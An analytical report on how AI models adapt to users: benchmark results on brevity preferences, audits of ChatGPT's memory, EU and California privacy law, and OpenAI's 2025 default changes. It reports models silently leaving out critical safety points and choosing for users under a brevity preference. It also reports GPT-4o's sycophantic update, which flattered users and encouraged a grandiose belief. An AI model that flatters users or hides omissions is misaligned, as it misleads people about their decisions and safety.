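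Five inexpensive models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro) answered the same questions with different memories. Two AI judges checked each answer, and a critical point counted as missing only if both agreed it was absent. The table shows the share of answers missing at least one critical point.

| What the model knew about the user | Gemini | DeepSeek | GLM | Luna | Haiku |
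|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the facts of the scenario | 16% | 7% | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| Stored: prefers short, simple answers | 64% | 23% | 27% | 12% | 14% |
| Stored: anxious, not good with numbers | 38% | 18% | 19% | 10% | 12% |
| Inferred from a remark in another chat | 29% | 14% | 16% | 7% | 9% |
| Complained about long answers earlier in this chat | 55% | 33% | 41% | 33% | 22% |
| Asked to keep this answer simple | 51% | 36% | 25% | 26% | 13% |

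A single stored line about brevity at least tripled the omission rate for every model. In 78% to 96% of the resulting omissions, neither judge saw any sign in the answer that something was missing. The judges often disagreed about such signs, so these percentages are rough.

Most of the effect comes from length. With the brevity line, Gemini's median answer shrank from 482 words to 38. Across all five models, answers written with a stored preference or trait missed a critical point 14 percentage points more often than the rest, but only 3 percentage points more often when Cahyono compared answers of equal length. The models dropped optional information more readily than critical points. Short answers can also be safe. In the generator scenario, a 23-word answer from Gemini included the instruction to keep the machine at least 20 feet from the house, garage, doors and windows, though it didn't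 explain why.

The last two rows of the table are relevant to the choice between common and inferred defaults because they involve no stored preference. Except with Gemini, answers left out more critical points when a user had complained twice about long answers in the same chat than when a user had a stored preference. The risk therefore comes from brevity, whatever leads the assistant to be brief. Making short answers the common default would probably cause similar omissions for everyone, including people who had never asked for brevity.

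Someone who has just asked for a simple answer remembers asking, but a preference stored in memory can affect answers months later. If Ruth said "shorter, please" about heat pumps in March, she won't be thinking of it when she asks about a generator in November. When the preference was stored among 18 other entries, it kept most or all of its effect in four of the five models and about half in Gemini.

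A stored preference for brevity also made some models decide things that should have been up to the user. Twenty of the scenarios have no single right answer, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With only the facts in memory, the models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. With the brevity preference added, Gemini did so in 38% and DeepSeek in 33%, while GPT-6 Luna stayed at 3%. Gemini told one parent to take the train to Edinburgh rather than fly, because it was greener and usually easier with young children, but didn't mention any advantages of flying.

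### Stated and inferred preferences compared

In the inferred version, the user had mentioned in passing, during an earlier chat about something unrelated such as organizing a garage or planning a dinner, that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. The model then wrote its own notes for later use. Gemini, DeepSeek and GLM recorded the remark every time, GPT-6 Luna in 99% of cases and Claude Haiku in 78%. GPT-6 Luna turned it into a general rule to use gentle language and keep tasks from feeling overwhelming. Piskala warned of this mistake of treating a passing circumstance as a lasting trait.

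The results for inferred traits look milder than those for the stated preference, but "Prefers short answers" is an instruction and anxiety about numbers is not. A fairer comparison is with a stored line that describes much the same trait. That line raised the share of incomplete answers by 6 to 22 percentage points over the neutral case. The inferred trait raised it by 3 to 14 points, and by less than the stored line in every model.

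The inference itself may do less harm than even these smaller increases suggest. Cahyono also ran the earlier chat without the remark. Only DeepSeek did clearly worse with the remark than without it, by 8 points. Gemini left out critical points more often whenever its memory contained any extra text, even three irrelevant lines.

Inferring a trait did no more damage here than storing a stated one, but the user was less likely to know that something had been left out. When the trait was inferred, 75% to 94% of omissions were not disclosed. When it was stated, this fell to 45% to 57% in Gemini, DeepSeek and GLM, whose answers more often included a note that they had been simplified. Some models also saved preferences that came from outside text rather than from the user, which is another reason to record each preference's source.

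None of the five models had to infer a preference for brevity from behavior alone, such as Ruth's habit of not asking follow-up questions. Developers would most like their products to make this inference, but the benchmark can't show whether it is more or less risky than the inferences it tested.

### Listing the essential points first

Cahyono tried two fixes in a harder version of the test, in which memory described an anxious user who likes short answers and the user also asked the model to keep it simple. The first was an instruction not to leave out anything that could affect the decision, and to say so if details were missing. For the second, the model first listed one to three points the user had to know, based on the facts and the question, without seeing the user's preferences. It then wrote a short answer that had to include those points.

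The table shows the share of answers missing a critical point, with the share that did so silently in brackets.

| | No repair | Instruction | Essential points first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68% (54%) | 58% (5%) | 44% (3%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% (39%) | 31% (8%) | 19% (0%) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37% (19%) | 26% (3%) | 16% (1%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26% (22%) | 26% (7%) | 17% (5%) |
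| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23% (18%) | 13% (2%) | 10% (1%) |

The instruction mostly led the models to add a note that something was missing, which has some value because the user can then ask for more. Listing the essential points first restored more of the content in every model except Haiku, where the difference was too small to be sure of. It also reduced the number of choices most models made for the user. DeepSeek's share fell from 60% to 15% and Haiku's from 40% to zero. But no model's answers became as complete as they were with neutral memory, and the method needs an extra model call for each answer.

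This design combines a common default with an individual one. Everyone with the same facts and question gets the same essential points, and the preference affects only how the assistant presents them and what it adds. If Ruth and Peter both own a generator and an attached garage, they both get the warning, and Peter also gets the chemistry of carbon monoxide.

It is unclear whether the omissions lead people to make worse decisions. Cahyono had GPT-6 Luna play the user, read each answer and make a plan. Its plans were harmful or uninformed in 20% of cases with neutral memory and 22% with the stored preference for brevity, a difference that could easily be chance. But a capable model can fill in omitted information that some people wouldn't know, such as the danger of carbon monoxide poisoning. AI models wrote and checked the scenarios, and Cahyono was the only human who reviewed them, so experts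 might disagree about which points are critical.

### Who the user seems to be

An assistant may also change its answers based on what it infers about the user. Cahyono cites earlier studies in which models gave less complete or less accurate answers when a prompt described the user as a layperson rather than a physician, as having low health literacy, as less educated, or as a non-native English speaker. If inferred profiles had the same effect, assistants would give their worst answers to the people with the most to learn from them.

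Cahyono's own results are more reassuring. Adding a line to memory saying that the user spoke English as a second language, had left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia made little difference to the answers. The largest effect was in Gemini, whose answers to second-language speakers missed a critical point 8 percentage points more often. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from chance. Telling the model that the user worked in the relevant profession didn't make answers more complete either.

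The measure covers only a few critical points in each answer, so it would miss differences in depth, respect or encouragement. For example, an assistant could warn everyone about carbon monoxide but explain less to someone who had left school early.

### A warmer tone and accuracy

Companies and users often want assistants to sound warmer. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five models to give warmer, more empathetic answers and compared them with the originals. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as factual and medical questions. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Models trained in the same way to sound colder did not become less accurate, so the warmth seems to have caused the extra errors, rather than the additional training.

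The experiment is good evidence about a default tone that a company trains into a model, although all five models are now old and newer training methods may be better at making a model kind without making it more likely to agree with users. It is weaker evidence about tone settings that users choose from a menu. Setting warmth to More in ChatGPT doesn't retrain the model, and may change its phrasing without affecting the accuracy of its answers. OpenAI could check this by asking the same factual questions under each setting and publishing the error rates.

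Such checks are easier with a common default. A company can test one tone thoroughly before release, as OpenAI had the chance to do before the GPT-4o update it later withdrew. ChatGPT's presets and finer controls already allow hundreds of combinations, and an inferred tone adds each user's stored beliefs and moods to them. The company can test only a sample of these combinations, so it can easily miss an error that appears only when the assistant uses a warm tone with a sad user who holds a mistaken belief.

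## What assistants store about users and what privacy law requires

Three audits of real ChatGPT accounts examined the older version of ChatGPT's memory. In each, ChatGPT had saved more than 95% of the memories without any request that the researchers could detect. Most tests of how AI models use stored preferences rely on invented profiles, so they can't show what an assistant saves about real people.

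### Audits of real memories

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the files of 80 regular ChatGPT users, recruited through Prolific, who had used this right and donated their data to research. The files record each time the model called the tool that saves memories, so the researchers could match every memory to the message before it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 users.

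In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) looked for health information in donated ChatGPT histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella describes a quicker analysis of donated accounts, done in a few hours with AI coding tools.

| | Dash and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque | Garimella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with memories | 65 | 766 | 766 |
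| Entries | 2,050 | 7,051 | 12,112 |
| Saved without a detected request | 96% | 95.4% | 99.4% |

The last two audits have the same number of users and overlapping countries, so they probably analyzed the same accounts and don't confirm each other independently. Their entry counts may differ because Zaman and Hoque combined memories from the same conversation.

The measured share of automatic memories depends on how researchers detect a user's request to remember something. Dash and colleagues searched for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". If Peter had written "from now on, show me the reasoning", they would have counted the resulting memory as automatic. Zaman and Hoque used a similar list in several languages and allowed for misspellings. These methods miss some requests, but probably too few to change the overall finding.

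ChatGPT selected nearly everything in these profiles, and few users in the audits had built theirs by telling it what to keep. The high share of automatic entries doesn't mean that people objected, since many would be glad not to repeat themselves.

### How sensitive the memories were

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label each memory using the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of memories and special-category data in 7%. Special-category data is the GDPR's term for information about health, religion, political opinions, ethnicity, sexual orientation and a few other matters. 91% of participants had at least one memory containing personal data, and 54% had at least one containing special-category data.

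These percentages are rough. Two of the researchers labeled 100 English memories by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. A few wrong labels in every hundred could halve or double a category that makes up only 7% of the total. Even so, the result suggests that OpenAI's efforts to steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details only partly succeeded.

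GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of memories. Nearly three quarters of these memories expressed a "desire", a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, such as wanting brief answers. Others were more personal. One recorded that a user had been lonely despite having friends and family, and another that marijuana helped a user slow down.

Zaman and Hoque report health information in 41% of memory entries, but 62% of those entries contained only details such as age, gender or occupation. The model that labeled the memory entries also scored 82% of them as having "no personal health data", so at most 18% would have any. High or extreme risk scores were about as common in memory entries (3.63%) as in conversations (3.62%), which doesn't support Zaman and Hoque's argument that memory disproportionately keeps the riskiest disclosures.

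The paper is more convincing on how a passing remark can become a lasting record. In one example, altered to protect the user, ChatGPT turned a question about current symptoms into a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The cough may have cleared up within a week, but the note could influence ChatGPT's answers to health questions months later.

In Garimella's data, about 65% of memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. The exceptions included a database username and password from a student's homework, and a list of psychiatric drugs with their doses. GPT-5 labeled the memories, and Garimella warns that the results may contain errors.

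About 6% of the memories identified someone other than the user, such as a child, a former partner or a colleague. Garimella writes that the GDPR doesn't clearly resolve how to treat these memories. The GDPR does give rights to anyone the data identifies, including someone the user only mentioned, but Naomi's ex-husband can't ask OpenAI to delete a note about him if he doesn't know it exists.

None of these samples represents ChatGPT's users as a whole. Dash and colleagues studied people, mostly in the US and Europe, who had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of use. All three audits relied on people willing to hand over their chats, and those with the most to hide may have declined.

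### The version of memory that the audits cover

All three audits cover ChatGPT's older saved memories. Zaman and Hoque open their paper with OpenAI's announcement of the 2026 version. But they collected their data in February 2026, before that version appeared, so their percentages don't describe it.

The newer memory may be harder for outsiders to study. As far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, the file users can download no longer contains memory entries. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* says users can quickly spot and delete a wrong fact they stated themselves, but a wrong assumption by the system is harder to see and can shape every later answer. The reviewer still left the feature on and advised most people to do the same, as long as they occasionally read their memory summary.

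### What users said and what ChatGPT concluded

A user who tells an assistant "I'm vegetarian" has chosen to disclose that fact, though perhaps not to have it stored. If the assistant instead infers it from repeated requests for lentil recipes, the user may not know that the system has the information.

Most of the saved memories were close to what people had typed. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare each memory with the user's messages and earlier memories, and it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else. Some memories looked unsupported only because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to.

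The researchers also report that 84% of memories were grounded in what the user had said. This figure measures overlap in wording between each memory and a text that included the user's earlier stored memories. ChatGPT wrote those earlier memories, so a mistake it repeated from them would count as grounded. When the researchers compared each memory with only the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%.

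### Inferring traits that nobody mentioned

Language models can infer far more than these notes contain. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models real Reddit profiles and asked them to infer traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of having people do the work.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, ran a similar test on the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated traits such as their age, gender or religion. Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta, then guessed each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. The table shows roughly how many users the model guessed correctly, calculated from the results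 for each group, and how many would have been correct if every user had been given the same guess.

| Trait | Model's guess | Most common answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket | 52% | 40% |

The model usually needed only the first 5% of a person's messages to settle on the right country or gender. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers also removed place names, so place names may partly explain the result for country. The language a person writes in is also a strong clue to their country, since someone who writes in Portuguese is more likely to be Brazilian than Pakistani.

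The gain for gender was modest and uneven. The model identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, often because it treated questions about software or finance as a sign of a male user. It also treated fluent English and technical skill as signs of living in the US or Britain, so it got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistani users. It didn't correctly identify the age group of any of the 59 people aged 45 or over.

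If an assistant set its tone by guessing who someone is, its errors would mainly affect people who don't fit the stereotype. Naomi, a 52-year-old programmer, might get answers written for a 25-year-old man. A system that adjusted only to her requests for more detail wouldn't need to guess her age or gender.

Among 212 Indian participants, the model did worst at inferring voting preference and age, and only somewhat better at inferring income. The study still shows that a company can't make a chat history anonymous just by deleting the sentences in which people describe themselves. OpenAI has announced age prediction, but the study doesn't show that it infers other traits.

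### Facts that surface in the wrong setting

A fact can be harmless in one setting and damaging in another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information goes to the people and purposes that fit the setting in which someone shared it, a standard she calls contextual integrity. Ruth wants her doctor, and perhaps her recipe assistant, to know about her diabetes, but not her landlord.

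In 2025, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues built CIMemories, a test of whether models share only the personal facts that a task calls for. As described in *Privacy Collapse* (2026), the test gives a model an invented profile with more than 100 facts about a person's health, money, legal affairs and relationships, then a task such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. It labels each fact as either needed for the task or inappropriate to share. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that leading models disclosed inappropriate facts at rates of up to 69%. That is the worst result rather than a typical one, and real profiles may contain fewer secrets that a model might wrongly disclose.

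One cause may be the way products supply memories to the model. Pulipaka and colleagues cite evidence that assistants usually place a fixed set of memories in the context at the start of each chat, whatever its topic, so the model has to ignore facts it should never have received. *Privacy Collapse* found that further training on harmless data can make a model worse at keeping information in its proper setting. A company therefore needs to repeat such tests after each update, even one unrelated to privacy.

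The harm can be minor but unpleasant. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a reporter describes asking ChatGPT for a picture based on what it remembered. The picture included a wedding ring, although the reporter was no longer married.

### Defaults under the GDPR

Article 25 of the GDPR requires that, by default, companies process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data they collect, what they do with it, how long they keep it and who can see it.

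Whether the article permits memory to be on by default depends mostly on how a company defines its purpose for using the data. If the purpose is to answer Ruth's question about heat pumps, her old chats are unnecessary and memory should be off by default. If it is to provide an assistant that learns her preferences, some memory is necessary. A regulator would probably not accept every purpose a company wrote down, but the article doesn't specify whether memory should be on or off by default.

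The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, for example by predicting their preferences or behavior. This is broad enough to include inferences about the tone a user prefers, so an assistant that infers that a user likes short answers is profiling them. Such profiling is legal if the company has a valid basis for it, and the basis it chooses affects which defaults are possible.

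Under the GDPR, consent requires a clear affirmative act. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in Planet49 (2019) that a checkbox ticked in advance doesn't count. A company that relies on consent for memory therefore has to leave memory off until the user agrees. In that case, the law requires something close to an active choice, although the company may let users postpone it.

A company can avoid this by relying on its contract with the user or on its legitimate interests. The contract is the weaker argument. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the court held that a company can rely on the contract only if personalized content is objectively indispensable to the service, and doubted that it was for a social network. ChatGPT lets users chat without personalization, which suggests that memory isn't indispensable to it either, though OpenAI could reply that continuity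 is part of what people sign up for.

Legitimate interests are a more suitable legal basis. The company must show that the processing is necessary for a real interest and that the user's rights don't outweigh that interest, and users can object. Memory could then be on by default, with a way to turn it off. The company could more easily justify storing a user's preferred answer length than details about their marriage.

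OpenAI and Google rely on different legal bases for memory under the same law. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* reports that OpenAI's European policy of June 2026 bases personalization, including memory, on contract and legitimate interests. The 2024 policy hadn't listed personalization as a separate purpose. Google relies on users' consent for Gemini's memory. OpenAI can therefore argue that it may turn memory on by default, while Google has committed itself to asking first.

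The rules may become looser. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, and that people have an unconditional right to object. This change would favor defaults that users have to switch off.

### When an ordinary fact reveals a sensitive one

The GDPR is stricter about special-category data. A company may process it only under one of a short list of exceptions, which doesn't include legitimate interests. For an assistant, the relevant exception is usually explicit consent.

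Three rulings by the EU court extend the protection of sensitive data to facts that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. This makes the protection harder to apply, because such facts are not labeled as sensitive.

- In 2022, the court considered a Lithuanian law that required officials to publish the name of their spouse or partner. It ruled that a name can count as special-category data because readers can deduce someone's sexual orientation from it.
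- In the 2023 Meta case, it ruled that visits to certain websites can reveal sensitive traits. The protection applies even if the conclusion is wrong and the company wasn't trying to find it out. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole set under the stricter rule.
- In 2024, it ruled that an online order for medicine that only pharmacies may sell is health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and might be for somebody else.

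None of these cases concerned a chatbot, and courts may distinguish between a system that could deduce a trait and one that does. Under a literal reading of the rulings, though, a company would find it hard to keep sensitive information out of a profile by blocking certain words. Suppose Naomi's assistant doesn't record her religion but notes that she wants halal restaurants and doesn't take calls on Friday afternoons. A reader could guess her religion from those two preferences, so the company would probably need her explicit consent to store them.

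Claude's opt-in setting for sensitive topics comes closer to explicit consent than ChatGPT's general warning about them. A user who mentions an illness to get advice has agreed to the use of that information in the answer, but the message can hardly count as explicit consent to long-term storage.

Zaman and Garimella cite an article by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, which argues that data protection law gives people rights over the data they provide but little protection against what companies infer from it. The article predates all three rulings. Protection against such inferences has improved since, but it is still weak for traits outside the protected list. For example, an assistant doesn't need explicit consent to infer that Peter is short of money, although the guess could embarrass him as much as one about his health.

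### Combining data across services

The EU's Digital Markets Act adds a rule for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The first six, named in 2023, included Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a designated core service with data from its other services, or use the core service's data in those services, unless it gives the user a specific choice and the user consents. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose within a year.

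Google Search and YouTube are designated services, so Google needs this consent before Gemini can draw on a European user's searches and viewing history. Gmail isn't designated, because the Commission decided in 2023 that it wasn't an important enough gateway between businesses and consumers. Combining only Gmail with Gemini therefore seems to fall outside this rule, though the GDPR still applies.

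The limit on repeated requests could matter as much as the consent itself. In the EU, refusing to connect Search or YouTube should stop, for a year, the kind of repeated invitations that Android Central's reviewer described. It is less clear whether tapping "Not now" counts as a refusal, and a company has a reason to prefer that wording to "No".

### California's rule on inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act defines personal information to include inferences a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, behavior or abilities. Both a note that a user prefers brief answers and a guess about the user's politics would fit this definition.

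In 2022, the state's attorney general said in an opinion that people can ask to see such inferences even if the company generated them internally or drew them from public sources. The company must disclose the inferences but can keep its algorithm secret. The right to delete is narrower because it covers information the company collected from the person, which doesn't clearly include inferences the company made itself. Ruth might therefore be able to see an inference about her but not be able to make the company delete it.

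For adults, California law mostly lets a company start using data and gives people ways to limit this later, so it does little to stop a company from turning memory on by default. People can restrict the use of their sensitive information to what the service reasonably needs, but only if the company uses it to infer characteristics about them. Regulations in force since January 2026 add duties for automated decisions on matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care, and companies already making such decisions have until January 2027 to comply. These regulations don't cover an assistant's choice of tone.

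### How far the law explains regional defaults

Some regional differences in feature availability are consistent with the law. Google left European markets out of the April 2026 expansion of Personal Intelligence, which combines the kinds of data that the Digital Markets Act restricts. xAI withheld Grok's memory from the EU and the UK. These decisions could also reflect uncertainty about how regulators would react, since Google already asks users elsewhere before it connects their apps.

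Privacy law doesn't explain every difference between assistants. Anthropic lists Claude's memory defaults by subscription plan and type of organization, with no separate default for Europe. OpenAI and Google rely on different legal bases for similar features. The law narrows a company's options and makes some of them riskier, but the company still chooses among them, and few companies publish their reasons. A late launch may also be due to translation or testing.

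### Ads based on past chats

The difference between regions is clearest in advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on February 9, 2026, for adults on the Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company can use past chats and memory to select ads when ad personalization is on. Users can turn off either the use of past chats and memory or all personalization, and ads then depend on the current chat. OpenAI doesn't explicitly state the US defaults for these settings, but they are probably on, since it tells users how to turn personalization off and its sample screen shows the switches on.

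ChatGPT users in Europe have to opt in to personalized ads. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) that ads would reach 31 European countries the following week. Its June policy gave no legal basis for advertising, but a revised policy does. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes three options in the revised policy. Personalized ads can use earlier chats and are based on consent. Generic ads use the current chat, location, time of day and type of device, and are based on legitimate interests. Users can also choose a free version without ads but with tighter usage limits.

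Digiday notes that the policy also lets personalized ads use data from advertisers. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* adds that people will see the choice before personalized ads begin. OpenAI didn't initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Switzerland is outside the EU and has its own data protection law, so OpenAI seems to have applied one cautious policy to the whole region.

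The legal basis for memory thus depends on its purpose. A European user's memory can be on for answers, because OpenAI relies on contract and legitimate interests for those, and off for ads, because it relies on consent for those. This fits the court's rulings. In the 2023 case, the court held that Meta couldn't rely on legitimate interests to show personalized ads without users' consent. In 2024, in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, it ruled that a company may not use all the data it holds for targeted ads without limits on time or type.

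California's best-known advertising right, which lets people opt out of ads based on their activity across different companies' services, would not have the same effect. An ad that OpenAI selects based on someone's ChatGPT chats doesn't depend on such activity, though an ad based on data from advertisers might. PPC Land reports that, according to OpenAI's April 2026 US policy, the company receives purchase data from advertisers and their partners.

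OpenAI states that advertisers can't see chats or memories, that ads don't influence answers, and that ads don't appear near conversations about health or politics. It doesn't specify whether a sensitive memory can help select an ad in an unrelated chat. If Naomi has told ChatGPT that she is trying to get pregnant, she won't see an ad beside that conversation, but she can't tell from the help page whether the memory might affect the ad beside her question about holidays.

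When personalization is on, the ad system can also use ChatGPT's personalized replies in the current chat. So a preference that ChatGPT inferred to give a better answer could reach the ad system even if the user never typed it.

### The case for inferring preferences anyway

Defenders of inference can point out that a visible profile gives people more control than they have over most data about them. This is a good argument if corrections work and the profile is complete, but ChatGPT's summary is incomplete.

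*HEAMS* (2026), a set of tests for memory systems, checks whether corrections work by comparing a system's answers about a fact before and after a request to change or delete it. It also measures how often a system recalls facts that the user's policy prohibits it from keeping. If companies published such results for their products, users would have better grounds for trusting that their edits and deletions work.

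Excluding sensitive topics by default is a second safeguard. It hardly limits how an assistant can adapt its tone, because the assistant doesn't need to know a user's religion to give shorter answers. It is less reliable for recommendations, where ordinary preferences can reveal the excluded trait.

Asking people what they want also creates a privacy risk. To get suitable recipes, Ruth might write in her instructions that she has diabetes. A system that learned from her choices could store "prefers recipes with little sugar", which reveals less, although someone could still guess the reason. People also disclose a great deal whether or not memory is on. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages they examined. If the company already stores a chat, a note that the user likes bullet points reveals almost nothing more about them.

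Garimella replies that memory is more than another copy of the chats because it is short, it lasts, and the assistant uses it in unrelated conversations. Anyone who wanted to learn about a person quickly would rather have the memory file than years of chats. This argument is persuasive for a file that lists medications and relatives, but hardly persuasive for one that records only someone's preferred answer length.

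Users can also reduce what a profile reveals by rewording their questions. Dash and colleagues built a tool that warns users when a message might produce a sensitive memory and suggests a neutral version. It would, for example, replace "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with a question about strategies for quitting. In a test with 36 messages, the researchers judged that about nine in ten answers remained useful. But the tool relies on people to edit their own messages, and someone in distress may not want to rephrase a plea for help as a general question.

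The amount of privacy harm depends on what the system stores. In the 100-user case, inference was better than the common default only while the average privacy harm stayed below 0.94 per user. If 54 of the 100 users had special-category data in memory, as in the audit by Dash and colleagues, and one in five of them suffered a harm of 10, the average would be about 1.1 and the common default would be better. A system that stored only each person's preferred answer length would avoid almost all of that harm and keep the full saving of 94.

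## What happened when ChatGPT's defaults changed for everyone

In 2025, OpenAI twice changed ChatGPT's default personality for nearly all its users at once, and both times reversed part of the change within days. After each launch, no comparable group kept the old default, so it is hard to tell what people objected to or how many objected.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned only "subtle changes" to how the model responded. Over the weekend, users began posting examples of extravagant praise from the model. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes one in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model encouraged the idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded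 that recent updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying".

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the flattery and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Lambert (2025) estimates in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that the episode lasted about three and a half days.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

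Before the launch, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it trusted the positive results over the testers' doubts.

The comparison made before the launch gave the wrong result. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, suggested that people probably prefer a flattering answer when they see two side by side, but hate flattery when they get it all the time. This fits OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A trial that measures only ratings of single answers could therefore favor a default that people would dislike after a week.

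OpenAI wrote in its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". It promised to let users choose from several default personalities. It later said it would treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when user tests looked good, and would announce small updates as well as large ones.

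The statement about a single default is true, but it doesn't explain what went wrong in April. OpenAI said the updated model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's rules already prohibited sycophancy, whether or not a user enjoyed it. A menu of personalities would have let annoyed users switch, but anyone who liked the praise would have kept using the faulty model.

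### GPT-5 and the loss of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for everyone with an account and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Many users found the new model cold. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and who missed its warmth. A day after the launch, Altman announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. Within a week, OpenAI was also reworking GPT-5's tone, according to Business Today's *OpenAI adjusts GPT-5 personality after user pushback, restores GPT-4o for paid users* (2025).

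The complaints are poor evidence about tone alone, because several other things changed on the same day. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, found that the biggest complaint in a Reddit question session with OpenAI was the loss of GPT-4o itself. The system that chose a model for each question also broke down for part of launch day, which Altman said had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

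GPT-4o had also been in ChatGPT for 15 months, long enough for people to think of it as theirs. Their protest shows that they hated losing it, but not that a new user would have chosen it over GPT-5. OpenAI would have to randomly assign new users one tone or the other to find that out.

When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That would be at least 700,000 people if it is a share of the more than 700 million weekly users OpenAI had in September 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that users protested again in February, partly because they found the newer model cold by comparison.

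The 0.1% probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o's tone. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, who had to select it themselves, and had since made the default warmer. Someone who liked GPT-4o but found its replacement good enough would not be counted.

### Letting ChatGPT choose the model

GPT-5 also changed how ChatGPT decided which model would answer. Before the launch, users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, had to select one from a menu. GPT-5 came with a router that chose between a quick model and a reasoning model for each question. The router's choice was an inferred default that lasted for a single answer. It was a default because paying users could still choose the reasoning model themselves.

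Three days after the launch, Altman said the share of people using reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% of free users, and from 7% to 24% of Plus users. Willison (2025) took this as a sign that few people had used the old menu to switch from GPT-4o. That is plausible, and it fits the experiments in which most people kept a default even when changing it was easy.

The router may not account for the whole increase, though. Dataconomy (2025) reports that OpenAI was raising the limits on reasoning at the same time, and many people were probably trying the new model. The figures also don't show whether the additional users got better answers or just waited longer for them. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the router itself drew complaints.

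OpenAI has since abandoned most of this automatic switching. Its *ChatGPT release notes* record that the switching ended for the Free and Go plans in December 2025 and for Plus and Pro in September 2026, although ChatGPT may still switch models for safety reasons. Free users now get a quick answer unless they press a "Think" button, and paying users have a slider. OpenAI said it made the December change to "maximize choice". Reasoning takes more computing power, so cost may also have been a reason.

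If the router caused much of the rise among free users, their use of reasoning probably fell after December. A later figure would help test how much the default mattered, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published one.

Automatic switching could also affect tone. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company wanted a deeper answer to feel like the same model taking more time, rather than a different model with its own style. Under the router, Ruth could have asked two questions in a row and got answers in two different styles without choosing either.

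### A year of new tones and controls

OpenAI responded to the complaints by changing the common default and by giving users more control over it. The table follows its release notes.

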